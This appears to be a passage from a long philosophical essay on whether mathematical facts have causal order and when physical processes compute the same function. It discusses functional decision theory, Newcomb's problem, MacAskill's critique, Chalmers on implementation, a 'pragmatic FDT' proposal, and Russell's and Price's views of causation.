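If logical direction is part of mathematics, this seems the best place to look for it. It matches an ordinary sense in which the digits come first, since one can work out a digit without knowing the xor but apparently can't work out the xor without knowing the digits.

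The length of a proof depends on the axioms it starts from. A geometer can take Euclid's parallel postulate as an axiom and prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. She can also take the claim about triangles as an axiom and, with Euclid's other axioms, prove the postulate. Ordering facts by proof length would therefore give every fact a fixed place only if one set of axioms were privileged.

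The author also wants to replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which make a claim very likely without proving it, because people are often confident of things they can't prove. Length is much harder to define for a heuristic argument than for a proof. One commenter on the post asked how the measure would represent a fact that counts against another. A proof of A can't make B harder to prove, so the overlap can't be negative, whereas probabilities can easily represent such cases.

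The algorithmic Markov condition of Janzing and Schölkopf does not order the two digits and their xor. It ignores how long a program runs, so the three facts share almost no information under it, like the displays of the error-free calculators. The post's measure does better only because it counts the steps a program takes.

Janzing and Schölkopf also suggest that a cause and the mechanism that produces its effect carry no information about each other. This can sometimes distinguish a → b from b → a. For example, altitude affects temperature. To describe the readings from a set of weather stations, one needs a list of their altitudes and a rule for how temperature changes with height, and the list doesn't help to state the rule. In the reverse direction, one needs a list of temperatures and a rule for how high a station is likely to be at each temperature. That rule depends on where people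 built the stations, so it shares information with the list. The true direction therefore gives the shorter description. But this method needs many stations, and a single sum has only one answer, so somebody would again have to choose which other sums belong with it.

### Order without a graph

Pearl's methods for inferring causes from correlations work badly when some variables are exact functions of others, as mathematical facts often are. On episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021), Garrabrant suggested that copies of one algorithm running in different places are a real example. If two calculators always show the right answer, then knowing the answer or either display makes the other two independent, so we can't tell from the probabilities which of the three is the common cause.

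*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaces the graph with a set of possibilities and a way of breaking it into factors. The transcript of Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as an example. "Small or large" and "even or odd" are factors of this set, because each combination of answers picks out exactly one number. A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors that settles its value. One variable comes before another if the first variable's history is part, but not all, of the second's.

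Garrabrant's simplest example uses two bits and their xor. Suppose 30% of a stack of cards have a 1 on them and the rest have a 0. A clerk copies each digit onto a new card and gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever digit it is. Someone who later finds the two stacks can't tell from their correlation which is the copy, because a correlation between two variables is consistent with causation in either direction. Garrabrant's method adds a third variable, the xor, which records whether the two cards match.

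Mismatches are equally common among originals marked 0 and originals marked 1. Among the copies, 21% of the 1s are mismatches, but only 5% of the 0s. So the mistake is independent of the original but not of the copy. The copy's history contains all of the original's history and more, so the original came first.

But if half the originals are 1s, mismatches are equally common for every digit in both stacks, so they give no evidence of which card comes first. Taken at face value, the independences would then require each card to come before the other. The four numbers show why, because they can also be divided into inner (1 and 2) and outer (0 and 3), and any two of the three divisions can serve as factors, with the third as their xor. The numbers alone don't make any pair more basic than the others. Only unequal probabilities could do that.

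Garrabrant thinks that this order can be about which concepts are more basic, as well as about time. He adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. On his account, color and number are more basic than grue and bleen because color and number are independent of each other.

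This notion of order is appealing for mathematics, where nothing happens at a particular time, but it requires facts about which things are independent of each other. We can get those facts for Goodman's symbols by counting how often each kind of symbol appears. For two particular digits that nobody has calculated, they come from the mathematician's opinions or from her choice of which other digits to count.

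### A gene that predicts two-boxing

If the arrows come from probabilities, Bentham's Bulldog may be right that FDT turns into a form of EDT. In his example, the predictor looks only for a gene and fills box B for people who lack it. Suppose half of people have the gene, and 90% of them take both boxes, compared with 10% of everyone else. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene, but learns that her algorithm returns "one box", will be 90% sure that box B is full. For an EDT agent in her position, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

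Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) think the agent should take both boxes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts a critic's claim that FDT recommends two-boxing when a trait alone determines what is in the box, because the contents and the choice don't depend on the same function.

Bentham's Bulldog is right if "dependence" means only that learning one thing changes how likely the other seems. But an agent can use her probabilities to draw the graph without evaluating her options by what her choice would be evidence for. If the gene is upstream of her choice, she cuts the arrow from the gene to her choice before she works out what each option is worth. Box B then has a 50% chance of being full whatever she does, so she takes both boxes. *Operationalizing FDT* also considers leaving the upstream arrows in place. Its author describes this as a variant of EDT and isn't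 sure which version is better. The collapse into EDT comes from leaving those arrows in place, regardless of how the agent arrived at them.

She does need a graph that puts the gene before the choice, but the gene, the choice and the prediction form the pattern that fits several graphs. Once she knows whether she has the gene, her choice is no further evidence about the prediction. This would also be true if her choice had produced the gene, in which case she should take one box. If she knows only how the three variables correlate, she can't tell which case she is in.

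The post answers that the agent knows about far more than three variables. It concedes that independence facts don't fully determine a causal graph, but argues that real graphs are rich enough that some such fact will usually show that one thing doesn't cause another. Here, the agent could look at her mother's genes. If the gene influences choices, mothers who have it will more often have daughters who take both boxes. If choices produced the gene, a mother's genes and her daughter's choice would be separate causes of the daughter's genes, and would not correlate. A predictor who models the agent's reasoning could also be detected, because his predictions would correlate with choices even among people with the same genes.

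This answer works well for genes, and something like it works for calculators. A calculator might sometimes stick and show 17 whatever the right answer is. For someone who hasn't done the sum, the fault is independent of the answer, and both correlate with the display. So the display is an effect of both, and she has evidence for a causal arrow from mathematics to a physical event. It is harder to find anything like a mother's genes or a sticking calculator that could show which of two *mathematical* facts comes first.

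### Whether independence is all there is

In *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that statistical relationships are all there is to causality, or at least that they fully explain why it matters for decisions. Suppose an EDT agent's beliefs fit a causal graph that includes her own decision process, and that she takes into account all the inputs to her decision. Those inputs screen off her choice from everything upstream, so learning what she chooses changes her expectations in the same way as setting it would. She will then agree with a CDT agent who uses the same graph.

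The argument doesn't require causal arrows to be physical. If an agent's choice still correlates with her twin's after she has accounted for the inputs, she can treat the twin's choice as an effect of her decision. Christiano thinks that people developed the concept of causality to make and understand decisions, and that it isn't part of the basic structure of the world. His view therefore applies to logical and physical causes alike.

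One commenter objected that people can't observe everything that goes into their decisions, so they can't take all of it into account. The agent with the unknown gene may be in this position. The "tickle defense" of EDT had the same weakness.

Another said that A → B → C and A ← B ← C reflect the same beliefs but are different causal claims. Christiano replied that the two graphs reflect different beliefs once they include a decision that affects A. In decision → A → B → C, the decision correlates with C, while in decision → A ← B ← C it doesn't. This test works for anything that an agent can affect, such as the knob on a grill. But no decision affects a digit of pi, so the test can't determine the direction of the link between two digits and their xor.

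On his view this is no loss, because no decision could depend on it. A third commenter suggested that the view may be right about the effects of one's own decisions but leave out how other things in the world affect each other, which people also want to know. Someone who believes that flames would cook meat in a world where nobody could ever turn a knob will agree that the view leaves something out. It is harder to say what it leaves out about the two digits, except that people apparently have to calculate them before comparing them.

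## Whether two physical processes run the same computation

An FDT agent who draws causal arrows from her decision function needs to know which physical processes they point to. A realist about logical causality also needs there to be a fact about which machines and brains compute that function.

### The foreign calculator

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same computation. He imagines a foreign calculator that works just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. For 6288 + 1048, our calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

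If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it computes a different function from ours. But if people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the calculator computes the same function in another notation. MacAskill thinks there are really just two physical processes, and that what they compute depends on how we read the displays.

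He says the same about Newcomb's problem, even when the predictor simulates the agent. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how we interpret its output, and she should take one box if it does and both if it doesn't.

A broad account of computation would count the simulation as running the agent's algorithm, but MacAskill thinks it would count far too many other processes as well. Suppose the physical process behind some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm. When she imagined her algorithm giving a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and take this into account when choosing between one box and two.

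Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agreed that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence. But he thought he already needed facts about which computations are running, because he believed these facts determine whether an organism is suffering. One could give up that view of suffering instead, so his argument doesn't show that there are such facts. The connection to suffering does explain why philosophers of mind had been arguing about the same question for decades.

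### Rocks that run programs

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) illustrates the idea with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature *T* to *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we label *T* and *T* + 2 as "0", and *T* + 1 and *T* + 3 as "1", the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing its output.

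Putnam's argument works for longer programs because an ordinary object is never in the same total state twice. It therefore has enough different states for us to label them with the steps of any program. John Searle similarly argued that what a complicated enough object computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

This would be a serious problem for FDT. We could label the rock's temperatures with the steps of an agent's deliberation, ending in "take one box". If such a labelling were enough to make the rock run her decision function, everything else would run it too.

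Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the labels have to fit what would have happened in other circumstances, as well as what did happen. Whenever the object is in a state labelled "0", it must reliably go into a state labelled "1". The rock fails this test, because a passing cloud could have kept it at the same temperature. The labels also have to cover steps that the program could have taken but didn't. A calculator that has just added 6288 and 1048 would also have given the right answer for 6288 + 1049, which is part of what makes it an adding machine.

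These conditions are easy to meet for programs that take no input. Chalmers showed that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays where you put it runs every such program. He concluded that these programs are too simple to describe a mind. When a program takes input, the object has to respond correctly to every input it might have received, so a clock and a dial are not enough.

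Suppose one device shows 0 whatever number you enter, while another works out whether the number is prime and then shows 0 anyway. If we give the first device a dial and a record of all its inputs, it still meets the conditions for running the prime-testing program. To avoid this odd result, Chalmers described programs as having many separate parts and required each part to correspond to a separate region of the object.

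The odd result is probably not a problem for FDT. Subjunctive dependence requires only that two processes give the same outputs for the same inputs. An agent would still have reason to cooperate with a twin that made all the same choices as she does by looking them up in an enormous table, even if nobody thought the table had a mind.

Mark Bishop argued in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every object goes through the steps that a program takes on one particular input. This weaker version of Putnam's conclusion might still seem to be a problem for FDT, because an agent who faces one decision has only one input.

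But she can't use a labelling like this. To label the rock's last state "take one box", she must already know that she will take one box, so she has nothing to learn from the rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint from Jack Copeland, who points out that people construct these labellings after they know the result, whereas they use a computer to find the result out.

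### What the minus sign leaves open

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock and make it extremely unlikely that any part of the US economy runs an agent's decision function, because that part would have to respond as she would to every problem she might face. If some part did, by a fantastic coincidence, a supporter of FDT should probably accept that it depends on her choice, as with the human and alien calculators. The economy example sounds absurd mainly because it seems so easy for part of the economy to match her decision function.

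But the conditions don't settle what the foreign calculator computes. It differs from ours in the same way for every sum anyone could enter, so both readings of the minus sign satisfy the conditions.

The same problem comes up in electronics. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, give the example of an ordinary AND gate, which can compute "and" or "or" depending on which voltage means "true". Its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true. If low voltage means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true.

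One could try to settle the matter by asking what the gate is for. On mechanistic accounts of computation, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Rocks have no such functions, so they are not computers. These accounts also explain how a machine can make mistakes. A calculator whose carry mechanism sticks still has the function of multiplying, but fails to perform it. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf defend a related view that appeals, where necessary, to functions involving things well beyond the device.

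These accounts may give us a fact about what the gate computes, but probably not the fact FDT needs. An agent needs to know what her twin will do, regardless of what function the twin's brain has. If an injury made the twin reach the opposite conclusion from hers, the twin's brain might still have the function of reasoning as the agent does, but the agent would lose money by relying on that function. If lightning assembled an exact duplicate of her in a swamp, its parts would probably have no functions, but it would still choose as she does.

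FDT may not need to settle which reading is right. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that a gate's computation is fully determinate once we specify how the gate behaves at each voltage. Similarly, anyone who understands both calculators knows that 7336 on ours corresponds to −7336 on the foreign one, whatever she thinks the minus sign means.

To see why this is enough, suppose the twins are built like the two calculators. The agent is a machine that cooperates by showing 1 and defects by showing −1, and its twin always shows the opposite sign. Whether the agent should cooperate depends on how the engineers have wired the twin's display to the payoffs.

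| What −1 on the twin's display does | Agent shows 1 (cooperates) | Agent shows −1 (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the twin cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Makes the twin defect | $0 | $1,001,000 |

She should cooperate under the first kind of wiring and defect under the second. The wiring is a physical fact, so nobody has to decide whether the twin computes her function in another notation or computes its negative. MacAskill's example is therefore a good objection to defining subjunctive dependence as computing the *same* function, but it doesn't show that the link between the two machines is a matter of interpretation.

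### The physical laws underneath

Chalmers's conditions concern what a physical system would do if it were in another state or received another input. These are ordinary physical counterfactuals, which we can often test by giving the system different inputs. If he is right, physical laws determine which systems run a given computation, and the twin runs the agent's function because of how the twin's neurons would respond to other problems.

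This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If we need causes to explain what it is for a brain to compute a function, and shared functions to explain subjunctive dependence, then explaining causation as a kind of subjunctive dependence is circular.

It also makes the parity reading harder to defend, because a function couldn't affect what a calculator displays without physical causes, whereas flames could cook meat even if nothing computed anything.

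A realist might reply that a bridge's strength is real even though it depends entirely on the bridge's materials and how they fit together. That's true, but the physical facts about the materials settle everything about the bridge's strength, and the physical facts about the twins don't settle everything FDT requires. We can use them to work out what the twin would do if she faced a different problem. FDT also requires an answer to what she would do if the function gave a different output for the *same* problem, which the function can't do. So physical causes can determine where the arrows go without explaining what it means to change the node they come from.

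Chalmers's conditions help with a paradox from Bentham's Bulldog. An agent's duplicate is psychologically identical to her at every moment before a prisoner's dilemma, and then defects. It seems that the agent should defect too. If she does, they run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. But if she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she should defect. One might reply that she is reacting to her duplicate's choice, so Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that she isn't, and asks which act she has most objective reason to choose.

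The paradox assumes that whether an agent and her duplicate run the same algorithm depends on what they end up choosing. On Chalmers's account, it depends on how each would respond to every situation, which is settled before either chooses. If they would respond identically and face the same situation, they will choose identically. An FDT agent would cooperate, and so would her duplicate, so the story couldn't begin with the duplicate defecting. If one can cooperate while the other defects, then either they already differed or chance played a part, and she can't count on their choices matching.

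### Predictors that become more sophisticated

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change suddenly for no good reason. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking problem, that inclines people to take one box and also causes there to be money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that the condition works through another agent, who checks whether someone has it and, if it will lead them to take one box, puts money in box B. MacAskill thinks that FDT's supporters will now want to recommend taking one box, because the agent is making a prediction.

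Two physical processes don't have to run the same computation. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the condition still comes before the decision in the graph. An agent who checks for the condition is like the gene predictor, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in either case.

Another version of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose we make the physical condition gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor who simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking two boxes at the start and one box at the end, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse its recommendation. Several commenters replied that this happens with any decision theory. If the price of one hotel gradually rises, at some point a traveler should switch to another.

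But the traveler is almost indifferent when she switches, so she loses only about a penny if she misjudges the moment. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the prediction depends on the agent's function, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. A tiny physical change that switched between these cases would therefore shift the comparison by $980,000.

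Physical causes can produce jumps this large too. If one domino in a row stands slightly too far from the next, the row stops falling, and it may no longer be worth pushing the first one. But in that case we can see that the outcome is different. In MacAskill's series, we can suppose that the predictions are equally accurate throughout and that the same people find their boxes full, so who gets the money would not change at the point where FDT's advice does.

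A realist could answer that changing how the agent reasons before the prediction would reveal the difference, because a simulation would respond to the change and a lesion wouldn't. This seems right, but the cases in between would respond to some changes and not others, which suggests that logical dependence, if it exists, comes in degrees.

Demski suggested something similar about another of MacAskill's examples, in which the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Perhaps a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affected how they make this kind of decision. If a Scottish agent who read it had chosen differently, the rest of that tenth might have too. This would slightly change how Scots choose overall, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

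The agent may also be unsure whether the prediction depends on her function. If *q* is her probability that it does, one-boxing is better when 979,000*q* > 1,000(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above about 0.1%. If *q* falls gradually as the predictor becomes cruder, then, like the traveler, she switches when the two options are worth the same to her. Someone who accepts the deflationary reading needs nothing more than this, but a realist still has to say where the dependence stops or what partial dependence means.

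### Pragmatic FDT

A 2026 proposal called "pragmatic FDT" avoids defining when two algorithms are the same and does without a theory of what would follow if a function gave an impossible output. An agent using it follows four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends, and what she expects it to be worth.
2. She looks for mappings between her own decision process and other processes in the world.
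3. For each mapping, she works out which decision would be best if the other process followed hers, taking into account the probability that the mapping holds. If it doesn't hold, she assumes that the other process behaves as CDT would expect.
4. She acts on the most valuable mapping if it beats the CDT act. Otherwise, she does what CDT recommends.

A mapping translates the inputs and outputs of one process into those of another. For the two calculators, it leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the output. If *f* is our calculator's function, *g* is the foreign calculator's and *m* reverses the sign, then *g*(*x*) = *m*(*f*(*x*)) for every sum *x*. For 6288 + 1048, *f* gives 7336 and *g* gives −7336, which is *m*(7336).

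The agent can use this mapping without knowing what the minus sign means, and she uses it only if it gets her more money. Two ordinary calculators on a desk give her no reason to do anything. With the machine twins, CDT recommends defecting. If −1 makes the twin cooperate, she can see from the mapping that cooperating instead would get her $1,000,000. If −1 makes the twin defect, defecting is still best, so she defects.

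Now suppose she plays the twin dilemma against a near-copy of herself, and there is a 0.9 chance that its choice will match hers. Assume that a copy that doesn't match will defect whatever she does. Then her options are worth

- Cooperate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Defect: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

So she cooperates. Her choice doesn't depend on how the copies that don't match are assumed to act. If they cooperated half the time, cooperating would be worth $950,000 and defecting $51,000, so the difference would still be $899,000. She always gains $1,000 by defecting against a copy that doesn't match, so she should cooperate whenever the chance of a match is above 0.1%.

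The comparison with CDT in the last step can go wrong, though. In a CDT calculation, the copy's choice doesn't follow hers, so defecting is worth $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the chance that the copy cooperates. If she is sure that she will cooperate, she is also sure that a matching copy will, so she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the copy cooperates. Defecting is then worth $901,000 in the CDT calculation, which is more than the $900,000 for cooperating, so she goes back to defecting. To prevent this, she has to suppose that a matching copy would also defect if she did.

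Pragmatic FDT accepts the deflationary reading. What the agent treats as depending on her choice varies with the mappings she can find and what she could gain from them. Two agents with different abilities could treat the same twin differently without either being wrong, and neither has to believe that a computation causes anything.

### Whether the mappings are arbitrary

Pragmatic FDT answers MacAskill's worry about notation, because an agent can use a mapping without interpreting the symbols. It also handles the US economy example, because nobody has found a mapping between a person's decisions and the economy that the person could exploit.

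It accepts that small changes to a predictor can change the advice from one box to both, or from both to one. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases its prediction on her nationality, and one box if the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both boxes in reality.

The proposal is less convincing when the predictor is a shrewd person who goes by gut feeling. Under the proposal, the agent would usually take both boxes in that case. But with Newcomb's payoffs, she should take one box if reasoning like a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A shrewd judge of character could surely predict well enough to make that much difference.

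The more serious problem is how much of the two processes a mapping has to cover. If it only has to fit the decision at hand, a stone with "cooperate" painted on it matches any agent who is about to cooperate. If it has to fit every problem the agent could face, a copy that differs only in being afraid of spiders doesn't match. Under pragmatic FDT, a mapping only has to cover the part relevant to the decision, and the agent uses ordinary judgment to decide which part that is.

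Her probabilities depend on this judgment. Suppose she and the near-copy both took a test with 100 problems. They agreed on all 90 problems about money and on none of the 10 about spiders. The chance of a match is 0.9 if she counts the whole test, but close to 1 if she counts only the problems about money. The astronomer with the two calculators had the same difficulty choosing which other sums to count.

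This makes no difference to her choice in the original twin dilemma, because cooperating pays so well. But suppose that mutual cooperation paid only $1,100, and defecting still paid $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the copy did. With a 0.9 chance of a match, and still assuming that other copies defect, cooperating is worth $990 and defecting is worth $1,000. If a match is certain, cooperating is worth $1,100. So what she should do depends on which problems she counts as similar.

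She can reduce the arbitrariness by testing more carefully, for example by looking for problems on which she and the copy disagree. She can also ask what test would distinguish a twin from a gene that predicts two-boxing. Pragmatic FDT excludes the gene because, to include it, we would have to see it change with the agent's decision. But we would never see a twin in a sealed room change with her decision either. The twin differs from the gene because we can give the twin and the agent the same problems and compare their answers.

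Like Chalmers's conditions, this is a test of how physical systems respond to different inputs. It can give her good reason to expect that her twin will choose as she does, but it can't show that her choice affects anything in the other room. An agent who uses pragmatic FDT doesn't need to believe that it does.

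## Whether physical causation is itself more than a useful device

A causal theorist may think that physical causes are real and logical ones merely convenient. When she turns the knob on a grill, her choice really does affect the flame, and she sees no comparable link between an agent and her twin. Yudkowsky granted in 2009 that this contrast is partly fair. But it holds only if physical causation can pass the tests that logical causality has struggled with, and some philosophers think it can't.

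### Russell's argument

Bertrand Russell (1912) claimed that physicists had stopped looking for causes because there aren't any. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and said it survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly thought it did no harm.

His best example is gravity. When planets attract one another, as Russell wrote in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays*, there is nothing one can call a cause or an effect, but "merely a formula". If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the positions of all the planets at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, then their positions at any other time *t* are

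*E*(*t*) = *f*(*e*₁, *t*₁, *e*₂, *t*₂, *t*)

From two observations of a system, an astronomer can calculate its configuration at a date before or after both. So the future determines the past in the same sense that the past determines the future, where "determines" means only that one quantity is a function of others. Russell regarded this as a purely logical relation.

Everyday causal claims have exceptions. Striking a match lights it, for example, unless the match is damp. A law that guaranteed a flame would have to describe the circumstances so fully that they would probably never occur again, and a law about a situation that occurs only once is no use to a scientist. Russell accepted that stones break windows, as long as this means only that broken windows have usually followed thrown stones and probably will again.

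He also rejected the idea that a cause determines its effect but not the reverse. On his view, the asymmetry comes from how we choose to describe the two events. Many different things can cause a death, while a dose of arsenic seems to lead to only one result, because "death" is a vague description. If we describe the effect as the exact state of the world five minutes later, and the cause simply as a dose of arsenic, many different effects can follow the same cause.

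According to PhilPapers' *causal eliminativism*, Russell later grew more accepting of causal terms in science, and a milder present-day view, called "neo-Russellianism", holds that causation exists at a higher level but not in fundamental physics.

The milder view seems right about how much Russell's argument shows. Fevers and traffic jams are real, even though they don't appear in the basic equations either. But a neo-Russellian has to explain why only some of the past events that could have influenced an outcome are its causes, when the equations don't single any out. The philosopher Hartry Field pointed out that if everything in the past that could have influenced a fire counted equally, Sam's prayer for the fire to go out would be as much a cause as the water from Sara's hose.

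### Acting without causal judgments

Some philosophers, called causal eliminativists, deny that anything in the world corresponds to our talk of causes. The standard objection to them comes from Nancy Cartwright, who argued in 1979 that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. For example, people with life insurance may live longer than people without it, but buying a policy is not an effective way to live longer.

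*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (Heitmann, 2024) uses a table, from a textbook by Pearl and colleagues, of how many patients recovered with and without a drug. The table makes the objection harder to avoid.

| Patients | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| High blood pressure | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
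| Everyone | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

The drug looks harmful in each blood pressure group but helpful overall. If high blood pressure makes people irritable, so that they forget to take the drug, a doctor should compare patients with similar blood pressure, and she will find that the drug does harm. If the drug instead works by lowering blood pressure, separating the groups would hide its main benefit, so she should use the overall figures and prescribe it. The figures are the same in both cases, so her decision has to depend on something else. The obvious candidate is whether blood pressure affects who takes the drug or the drug affects blood pressure.

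Eliminativists, who think every causal claim is false, seem unable to follow the advice to value options by how likely they are to cause good outcomes. If they followed it, they should value every option at zero.

An eliminativist can reply that the doctor needs to know only whether more patients would recover if all of them took the drug, not what causes what. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a golfer only wants a ball off its tee, and his friend Ada will hit it if he doesn't. If he swings, his swing causes the ball to move, but this gives him no reason to swing, because the ball would have moved anyway. What he should do depends on what would happen if he acted differently, even when that differs from what his action would cause.

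The golf example is convincing, but the eliminativist still has to say which claims about "what would happen" are relevant. An agent facing Newcomb's problem might reason that if she took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen this and put the million inside. Causal theorists exclude this reasoning, which they call backtracking, because her choice doesn't cause the prediction. An eliminativist who wants to agree with them has to exclude it without mentioning causes.

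### A direction from the early universe

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer have an account of why some physical processes happen in only one direction of time. It starts from entropy, which roughly measures how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same to us. Cream mixes into coffee and doesn't separate again because vastly more arrangements look mixed than unmixed. The laws of classical mechanics don't explain this direction, since they allow any process to run backwards. Albert and Loewer explain it by adding that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

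They then treat every microscopic arrangement compatible with that beginning as equally likely, in a sense that physicists can make precise. Together with the laws, this gives a probability for every event we could observe. Let *M* be the large-scale state of the world when an agent decides. If she decided on act *A*, the chance that *B* would happen is

P(*B* | *A*, *M*, the laws, a low-entropy beginning)

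The formula has no term for causes, but it gives very different results for the past and the future. The present is full of records of the past, such as footprints and photographs, and given a low-entropy beginning these records are nearly always accurate. Once *M* is in the formula, changing a decision therefore barely changes the probability of earlier large-scale events, but it can greatly change the probability of later ones, because there are no comparable records of the future.

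In Newcomb's problem, *M* includes whatever is in box B. Changing the agent's decision does not change what is in the box, so the formula favors taking both boxes. The eliminativist has therefore ruled out backtracking without using causation.

But Heitmann uses the same physics to defend causation. He argues that we can construct a causal graph from these probabilities, and that this explains why causes come before their effects and why the Markov condition holds. He thinks both are consequences of what our universe happens to be like. He compares the direction of time to the difference between up and down. Aristotle thought space itself had an up and a down, whereas we now explain the difference by the direction of gravity near the Earth's surface, and still consider it real.

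An eliminativist and a defender of causation can accept all the same physical facts and disagree only about whether to call something we can derive from them "causation". That disagreement seems largely verbal. For the question about logical causality, it matters more that the derivation gives physical causation a direction that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Arithmetic has no similar derivation, because mathematical facts don't have earlier and later states or an entropy that rises between them.

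But the formula only covers what would happen if somebody decided differently, and needs extending to cover what would happen if a volcano erupted. Some philosophers think causation has this connection with decision-making because the concept comes from decisions.

### Causes from an agent's point of view

In a 1993 paper, Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued that the idea of a cause is tied to our ability to act. Roughly, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for an agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to color. On a familiar theory, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions, so one can't explain redness without mentioning how people see. Menzies and Price thought one likewise can't explain causation without mentioning how people act.

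Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, goes back over four objections to this view.

- It confuses how we find out about causes with what causes are.
- It is circular, because "bringing about" is already a causal idea.
- It can't explain causes that nobody controls, such as the Earth's revolution around the sun, which causes the seasons.
- It implies that without people there would be no causes.

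Each objection to the agency theory has a counterpart for color. One objection is that tomatoes would be red even if nobody existed to see them. This is compatible with defining red by how things look to normal observers, because the tomatoes would still look red to such observers if there were any. Similarly, a world without people could contain events that would be useful means for an agent if there were one. Menzies and Price answered the charge of circularity by saying that children learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any general concept of a cause.

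Price now thinks the project should be to explain why creatures like us came to talk about causes, rather than to say what causation is. An anthropologist can mention causes when explaining how people acquired the concept, just as she can mention red things when explaining how people came to use the word "red". This deals with the circularity, but it no longer answers whether causes are real, which Price doesn't think is a useful question.

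The agency view also has trouble with particular events, such as Ada's golf ball. If the golfer does swing, everyone will agree that his swing moved the ball, even though swinging wasn't an effective way to bring about something that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Our concept of a cause seems to include more than an agent needs to choose well.

### A coin that lands tails when you bet

Price has a further argument, bearing directly on Newcomb's problem, that compares causation with chance. Lewis thought we understand an event's chance partly through how confident we should be that the event will happen. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes that, similarly, a fact about what depends causally on an act is a fact about how confident a deliberating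 agent should be of each outcome, given that she performs the act.

He supports the comparison with a story. God offers an agent a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if she correctly bets on heads or $50 if she correctly bets on tails, so the expected values are $50 for heads and $25 for tails. Satan then truthfully tells her that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets, but behaves normally when she doesn't. Given this information, heads is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1 and tails is worth 0.99 × $50 = $49.50.

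It seems obvious that she should bet on tails. Lewis agreed that inside information about how a coin will land should override its chances. But Price argues that this conflicts with Lewis's CDT once she can decline to bet. She then knows from Satan only how the coin will land *if* she bets. Under Lewis's CDT, she should ignore any connection between her act and the outcome that isn't causal. Her bet doesn't cause a fair coin to land tails, so she should bet on heads. She would therefore bet on tails if she had to bet, but on heads if she could decline, which makes little sense when declining is worth nothing.

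Price concludes that we can either say that the coin causally depends on her bet, in which case CDT recommends tails, or keep the ordinary idea of causation and admit that in strange cases it isn't a good guide to action. He thinks both descriptions are also available for Newcomb's problem with a suitably uncanny predictor, and that she should take one box on either.

Lewis said that his theory wasn't meant for agents who believe they can foresee the outcomes of chance processes. Price thinks this gives up on the cases where the dispute with EDT matters most. A better reply for a causal theorist is that the coin and the box differ in what would explain the correlation. If a coin really landed tails whenever somebody bet on it, and nothing else explained this, most people would suspect that betting affected the coin. But if the predictor scanned the agent's brain, the scan explains why the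 box is full when she takes only one.

Price partly allows for this. He doesn't think agents should act on every correlation, and he agrees with causal theorists about more realistic cases like the smoking lesion. For him, the relevant probabilities are those of an agent who is still deciding, who treats her act as open and so doesn't take it as evidence of what led to it.

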